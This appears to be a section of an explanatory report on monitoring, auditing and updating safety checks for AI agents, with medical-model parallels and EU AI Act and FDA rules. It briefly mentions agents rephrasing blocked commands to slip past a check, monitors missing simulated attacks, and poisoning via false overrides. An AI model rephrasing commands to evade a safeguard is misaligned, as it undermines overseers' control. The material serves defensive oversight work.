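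Monitoring can help a developer decide when to audit a check. In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) trained small models called probes to read a check's internal state and estimate the probability that its verdict is wrong. They used one probe for passed outputs and another for blocked ones. Separate probes are useful because an error on a passed output is always a miss, while an error on a blocked output is always a false block. They point out that the block rate can't reveal harmful outputs that the check misses, because those outputs are counted as passed.

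When the estimates suggest a sustained change, the developer labels new cases and updates the probes. The developer deploys the update only if misses and false blocks stay within set limits on cases kept out of training. If no update passes within the label budget, the developer retrains the check itself. In a simulation with 100 episodes of changing traffic, updating the probes was enough in 79 episodes, or 87 when more labels were available.

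The monitor detected all ten types of simulated attack, but only after the attack made up a median of 11.5% of traffic. The check wrongly passed between about 10% and 41% of the attack traffic, depending on the type, so these misses could make up between 1% and 5% of all traffic before the alarm. Sandoval and Topcu also warn that some changes don't affect the monitored signals. The method is better suited to detecting large shifts than rare but severe misses.

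### Releasing an update in stages

Uber first runs a new policy in shadow mode, where the policy judges live traffic but its verdicts have no effect. Staff can compare these verdicts with those of the active policy. Like a silent trial in a hospital, shadow mode can't show how people or the generator will respond to the new policy's verdicts. For instance, an agent may rephrase a blocked command, and the new policy might allow the rephrased version.

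The next stage therefore applies the policy to a small part of the traffic. If an agent takes 100,000 actions a day and the new check handles 1% of them, the developer gets about 1,000 real cases a day, close to the number needed for the 900-output audit. If the update has raised the miss rate to 2%, about 20 harmful actions get through on the first day, compared with about 2,000 in a full release.

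If the results are bad, the developer needs to be able to restore the old version quickly. Uber releases each policy as a fixed snapshot and uses the same snapshot at every stage, so later edits can't alter what it tested. SESG trains each version from the base model, so Sangfor can discard a bad round without carrying its changes into the next one. A developer who continues training a check from its latest version needs a saved copy of every earlier one.

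### Why fewer overrides can mean a worse check

Companies may be tempted to compare versions of a check by their overrides, which are easy to measure. The table compares four invented checks on 10,000 actions, 100 of them dangerous. It assumes that users override every false block and 86.4% of correct blocks, the rate at which Anthropic's testers approved dangerous commands, and that nobody reports misses.

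| Check | Dangerous actions blocked | Harmless actions blocked | Overrides | Verdicts nobody corrected | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current version | 90 | 100 | 178 | 98.2% | 10 |
| Better version | 95 | 20 | 102 | 99.0% | 5 |
| Looser version | 50 | 50 | 93 | 99.1% | 50 |
| No check | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100 |

The better version makes fewer errors of both kinds, but the looser version has fewer overrides and agrees with users more often. The number of overrides is therefore a poor way to choose between versions, because removing the check altogether would reduce it to zero.

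Pal and colleagues similarly note that block rates and disagreements between a new policy and the active one help staff find cases worth reviewing, but aren't error rates. Overrides are useful in the same way. A sudden rise after an update is a good reason to look for new false blocks, and reviewers can label those cases independently.

### When a working model looks wrong

Judging a model by later outcomes can mislead in the opposite direction. When doctors act on a correct warning and prevent the illness, the warning looks like a false alarm. For example, suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients. Without treatment, 60 of those 100 would fall ill, as would 20 of the 900 it didn't flag.

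| | No treatment | Treatment prevents half of the 60 cases | Treatment prevents 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who fall ill | 60 | 30 | 6 |
| Apparent share of warnings that were right | 60% | 30% | 6% |
| Apparent share of ill patients the model flagged | 75% | 60% | 23% |

The model is equally good in every column. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, found this effect in simulations based on a published hospital model. The more often treatment followed a warning and the better it worked, the worse the model appeared. They warn that a hospital could respond by updating or abandoning a model that was helping patients. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, write that an update based on such data may remove the signals that made the model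 useful.

Ansari and colleagues correct the figures by estimating how many cases the model prevented. If $D$ is illness and $A$ is a warning, the share of warnings that were really right is

$$P(D \mid A) - \frac{CE}{P(A)}$$

where $CE$ is the change in the overall illness rate that the model caused. In the middle column, the model prevented 30 cases among 1,000 patients, so $CE$ is −0.03. The corrected share is 0.30 + 0.03/0.10, or 60%, as it should be. The method worked in their simulations, but it depends on a good estimate of the treatment's effect. Hidden differences between treated and untreated patients can spoil that estimate.

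Withholding scores from a random group of patients would also work, but it raises the ethical problem already described. A developer testing a command check can often use a safer method, which is to run the blocked command in an isolated copy of the project. For a bulk branch deletion, the copy would show which unmerged work the command would have destroyed. Reviewers could then judge the block on the evidence available at the time, much as with evidence-based rewards, rather than on harm that never occurred.

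Performance can also appear to change because the model is being used on a different group of people. Davis and colleagues describe a model at Vanderbilt University Medical Center that predicts suicidal thoughts and attempts. During its first year, doctors typically had to screen 19 flagged patients to find one with the predicted outcome. In February 2021, that number jumped to 136 after the hospital began using the model on a much broader population. Among patients like the original ones, it was still 22. Retraining might have helped with the new group, but the jump didn't mean that the model had got worse for the original one.

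### The EU AI Act

*Article 15* of the European Union's AI Act addresses both feedback loops and poisoning in high-risk systems, which include AI used in hiring, education, law enforcement and some medical devices. If a high-risk system continues to learn after release, its developer must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence its future inputs, and take suitable measures against any feedback loops that remain.

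Article 15 separately requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who try to alter their behaviour. Where appropriate, developers must have measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, which would include false overrides from hijacked accounts.

These requirements don't yet apply because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it took effect on 27 July 2026. According to the law firm Cooley, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in the listed high-risk uses, from 2 August 2028 to AI safety components in regulated products such as medical devices, and from 2 August 2030 to high-risk systems intended for public authorities. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the new timetable covers the part of the Act that contains Article 15. Cooley's summary of the amendments lists no change to the article's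 wording.

The postponement gives regulators time to finish technical standards. Article 15 sets no limit on how far a check may drift and requires no particular audit size, so developers will depend on those standards for the details. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal problems in the Act's provisions on robustness and cybersecurity. The European Union's amending law also requires the Commission to publish guidance on post-release monitoring plans, including a template, by 2 September 2027.

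A typical coding agent probably falls outside the high-risk rules unless someone uses it in one of the listed areas. It's unclear whether a check that its developer retrains every few months "continues to learn" in the sense of Article 15, or whether each version counts as a new product. Cooley explains that systems already on the market before the relevant date don't have to meet the new obligations if their design doesn't change significantly. Extensive retraining might count as such a change.

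### FDA change plans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally requires medical device manufacturers to submit a new application before making a software change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, according to McDermott+'s *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Devices*. For a model that retrains regularly, this could mean repeated applications.

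A predetermined change control plan lets a manufacturer seek approval in advance for a set of changes. The FDA issued the final version of its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025. According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, the plan should contain the intended changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and an assessment of their effects.

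Suppose a manufacturer sells a model that predicts which emergency patients will need a hospital bed. Its plan might allow retraining every six months on new admissions, with the same inputs and purpose. The plan could require each version to pass tests on patients from several hospitals, limit how far accuracy could fall for any age group, and explain how to restore the old version. If the manufacturer later wanted the model to recommend treatment, the plan would not cover that change. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the guidance also explains when a modification still needs a new application.

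The developer of a coding agent could borrow the method in the FDA's guidance by writing down, before collecting any overrides, which verdicts retraining may change, which tests the new version must pass and who can stop the release. The guidance places no duty on that developer because it covers only medical devices. It isn't binding for medical devices either. The law firm Knobbe Martens quotes the FDA's standard statement that such documents don't create legally enforceable responsibilities.
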